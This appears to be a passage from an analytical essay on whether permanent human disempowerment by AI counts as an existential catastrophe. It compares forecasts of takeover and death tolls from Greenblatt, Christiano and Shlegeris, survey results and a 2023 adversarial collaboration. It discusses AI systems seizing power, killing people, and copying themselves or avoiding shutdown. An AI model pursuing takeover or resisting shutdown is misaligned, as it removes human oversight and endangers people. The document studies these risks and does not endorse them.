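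The premise about potential is a definition, so people can reject it but can't prove it false. The premise about control is nearly a definition too, although competing AI systems might leave nobody in control of the outcome. Most of the disagreement is about how good a future under AI would be.

### Whether survivors could live well

An AI system that held all the power might keep people alive because doing so would take so little of its time and resources. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that sparing humans would probably delay the system's industrial expansion by less than a month. That would use up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Even a very weak preference for human survival, perhaps left over from training, could therefore be enough for the system to spare them.

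Keeping people alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans might satisfy the same weak preference. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take more resources than preserving its people, though still less than a billionth of the total. One reader put the chance that the system would care about humans even slightly at no more than 10–15%, arguing that training good enough to produce such concern would probably have prevented the takeover.

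Suppose the survivors did live well. Billions of galaxies are in principle within reach, so even a billionth of them would be several galaxies. Humans with that share could be richer than anyone in history and still have lost almost everything they might have had. Some readers will find it absurd to call this a catastrophe. They are objecting to the definition, which compares the outcome with the best possible future, whereas people usually judge a disaster by comparing life after it with life before.

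### Whether a good future run by AI would be a loss

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* quotes Ord's remark that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. If AI systems were such agents and built a civilisation full of knowledge, friendship and joy, they might fulfil humanity's potential in Ord's sense even if no human had any say. But a system can be extremely capable without being conscious or caring about anything worthwhile, so its success alone would not show that the future had gone well.

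The answer also depends on how one measures potential. Carlsmith considers three measures: the value of the best future still possible, the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy, and the expected value of the future given what people will probably do.

In an invented example, the best future is worth 100 and a mediocre one is worth 10. With the best policy, humans would have an 80% chance of the best future and would otherwise get the mediocre one. A hopeful forecaster thinks humans' real chance is 50%, and a gloomy one thinks it is 20%. An AI takeover then fixes the value of the future at 30.

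| Measure of potential | Before the takeover | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still open | 100 | 30 | −70% |
| Expected value with the best policy | 82 | 30 | −63% |
| Expected value, hopeful forecaster | 55 | 30 | −45% |
| Expected value, gloomy forecaster | 28 | 30 | +7% |

The takeover destroys most of humanity's potential on the first two measures, but the gloomy forecaster expects it to improve matters slightly. "Potential" normally means what somebody could do, which favours those measures. Adopting them means accepting that an existential catastrophe could leave the world better than it would probably have been otherwise.

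So a permanent loss of control would not be an existential catastrophe if the AI systems that took over happened to build something close to the best possible future. There is still good reason to expect a large loss. People have often been badly wrong about what matters, as slave-owning societies were, and later generations could correct their mistakes. If AI systems with fixed goals held all the power, nobody could correct a mistake in those goals.

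### Views that value only present people or self-government

Some people think that only people alive now matter, or that they matter much more than people who might exist later. On either view, extinction is a very different kind of outcome from a painless loss of power. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, while a takeover that spared them all and cured their diseases might even be good for them.

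Greenblatt writes that it should make little difference to what most people do whether a takeover would kill 25% of humanity or 90%. That makes sense for someone who cares mainly about the far future, since AI systems would control it in both cases. But for someone who cares only about people alive today, the difference between about 2 billion deaths and 7.4 billion matters enormously.

Other people value self-government for its own sake. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever somebody else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, humans would lose something important under AI rule however well the systems treated them, and an excellent future would not entirely make up for it.

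This explains why disempowerment would be a loss, but not why it would be comparable to extinction. Most people would rather live under a benevolent dictator than die. One can also object that humanity has never governed itself as a whole, and that most individuals have little influence outside their own lives. A defender can reply that humans have at least been able to overthrow rulers and reform institutions, and that a permanent loss of control would end that ability.

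The three views therefore differ most on a future in which people live comfortably under AI systems that use the rest of the universe well. Someone who values the whole future would see no great loss, someone who values only present people might see a gain, and someone who values self-government would see a serious loss.

### Reserving the word for extinction

Swoboda and colleagues would mainly use "existential risk" for the risk of extinction, because most of the debate about AI is about extinction. They also found that both sides use their terms loosely. One critic treated "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as the same thing, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio seemed to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms.

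They include Carlsmith among the writers who focus on disempowerment that ultimately leads to extinction. But in the 2022 version of Carlsmith's report, permanent disempowerment is itself the existential catastrophe. At least one of the best-known arguments about AI risk is therefore broader than the usage they propose.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger also concentrated on extinction in their 2020 research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. They chose AI that humanity could not survive as their threshold, partly because people are more likely to agree that this would be bad. Such agreement helps anyone who wants researchers with different values to work on the same problem. As the three views above show, those researchers would disagree about how bad a gentle loss of power would be.

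If "existential risk" meant only the risk of extinction, however, it would duplicate the precise term "extinction risk" and leave English without a name for the wider class of risks that includes permanent dystopias. The choice of word doesn't change how bad or how likely disempowerment is, so a writer who reserves "existential" for extinction still has to say how much disempowerment matters.

### Forecasts that separate takeover from deaths

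Few forecasters have estimated the chances of disempowerment and mass death separately. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of a takeover. His estimates imply that most people would survive about half of such takeovers.

Christiano added a 9% chance that most humans would die for other reasons during the upheaval that powerful AI would bring, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance that humanity would spoil its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. These brought the total chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI to 46%. Christiano warned that he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another. The figures are one well-informed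 person's estimates from before most of the recent progress in AI.

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research take a takeover as given and ask who would survive it. The chance of extinction within 300 years comes out at about 25%. Most of that (15 points) comes from industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable. The rest comes from AI systems that kill people to win or keep power, and from a smaller chance that they want people dead for some other reason. If humanity survives, about 35% of people still die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

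0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

which Greenblatt rounds to 50%. "Death" here includes changing people so drastically without their consent that they would consider it as bad as dying, so a doctor might count fewer deaths. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

On these figures, humanity survives three in four takeovers, but many of those still kill large numbers of people. A takeover that killed a third of humanity would count in a table of catastrophes that kill more than 10%. Such a table would therefore miss fewer than three quarters of takeovers, but Greenblatt's figures do not determine how many fewer.

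Another reader expected intermediate death tolls to be rare. Among airliner accidents that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers. The reader argued that a conflict with a hostile superintelligence would be similar, because people would fight back and either stop it early or lose all their defences at once. This reader expected a takeover to kill 89% of people on average, which would make disempowerment without mass death unlikely. The analogy is not very strong, because nobody controls a crash once it begins, whereas an AI system could stop killing when people surrendered.

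Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said in 2026 that the chance of an AI takeover within ten years was about 35%, and mostly agreed with Greenblatt's notes. Multiplying that figure by Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that a takeover leads to extinction gives about a 9% chance of a takeover that causes extinction and about a 26% chance of one that humanity survives. Greenblatt also works at Redwood, so their agreement is weak evidence that his estimate is right.

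Surveys usually combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey question that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 responses was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the discussion began, but people who attend an event about existential risk are not typical.

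In February 2026, 59 people who had been invited to a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their comments show that they read the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Two respondents could therefore both answer 25% and still disagree widely, if one meant only extinction and the other only a comfortable loss of power.

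### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed attempt to explain why forecasters disagree about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what divides them. It recruited 11 "concerned" experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement, and 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts). The participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

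The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that, for at least a million years, either the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year, about a hundredth of its 2022 level, or the population stayed below a million. The organisers had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but could not find a clear test for when humanity had lost its potential.

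Under this definition, it would not be an existential catastrophe if AI systems ran a booming economy while billions of people lived comfortably but had no power. Greenblatt thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% over the eight weeks, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

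The groups were much closer on a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, or people's average rating of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10.

| What AI causes | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the broader outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
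| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of them within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The Forecasting Research Institute stresses the last row, in which the groups nearly agree. Two things changed between the first row and the last. Broadening the outcomes cut the gap by 2100 from a factor of about 170 to less than 5, and extending the period cut it to 1.3. The sceptics expected much the same amount of harm as the concerned group but spread it over centuries. (Their medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, more than their 30% for the whole millennium, because medians need not add up.)

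This agreement does not extend to painless disempowerment, because the broader outcomes also leave it out. If AI systems ruled and people rated their lives at 7 out of 10, nothing on the list would have happened. The concerned group's median forecast was a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, compared with 1% for the sceptics, so the concerned group was not mainly imagining comfortable survivors.

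The closest question to disempowerment that Rosenberg and colleagues asked was when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. To count, AI's power over humans would have to match or exceed humans' power over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

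Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics expected a long delay before this ability gave AI power, because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might decide not to deploy the most capable systems. These are reasons to doubt early disempowerment as well as early extinction. The sceptics also doubted that AI could hunt down every last human, but that is a reason to doubt only extinction. The groups would therefore probably disagree less about permanent disempowerment by 2100 than they did about extinction, but they would still disagree.

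### What each kind of table leaves out

Christiano's figures can be arranged as two risk tables, one only for events in which most people die and one for all irreversible damage to humanity's future.

| Outcome | Table of deaths | Table of existential catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover in which most people die | 11% | 11% |
| AI takeover that most people survive | – | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons | 9% | 9% |
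| Other irreversible damage | – | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 46% |

More than half of the risk in the second table is missing from the first, which counts deaths. A lower death threshold would bring some of the missing takeovers into the first table, since a takeover that most people survive could still kill a billion.

Suppose that AI systems did all their killing with pathogens and nuclear weapons. Under the counting premise, the 11% for deadly takeovers would then move to the entries for those weapons, and an AI entry in the table of deaths would fall to zero. The other 11% would still need an entry in the table of existential catastrophes. In the six-path example, the forecaster kept 2% under AI for the same kind of case, even when counting by instrument.

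A defender could extend the counting premise from killing to coercion, so that a takeover achieved by threatening to release a virus would count under pathogens. But an AI system that gained control through money, persuasion and people's dependence on it would have used no weapon. An entry for pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on infrastructure could not include that case without changing its meaning. The table could include it under an entry for AI takeover, or under one named after the outcome, such as "permanent loss of power", which would also cover dictators who used AI.

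Most of the forecasts that people quote measure catastrophe by deaths, including those from the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median forecasts for this century were 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause. Adding an illustrative 5 percentage points to both figures, for AI takeovers that kill too few people to be included, would raise AI's share from 67% to 75%. The share would rise less, or even fall, if the forecasts also included permanent dictatorships in which AI played no part.

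The panel did ask about one loss of power that need not kill anyone. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two now. This suggests that experts expect AI to affect who holds power. But the forecast can't be used to fill the gap in a table of existential catastrophes, because humans would still rule those countries, and countries have often returned to democracy.
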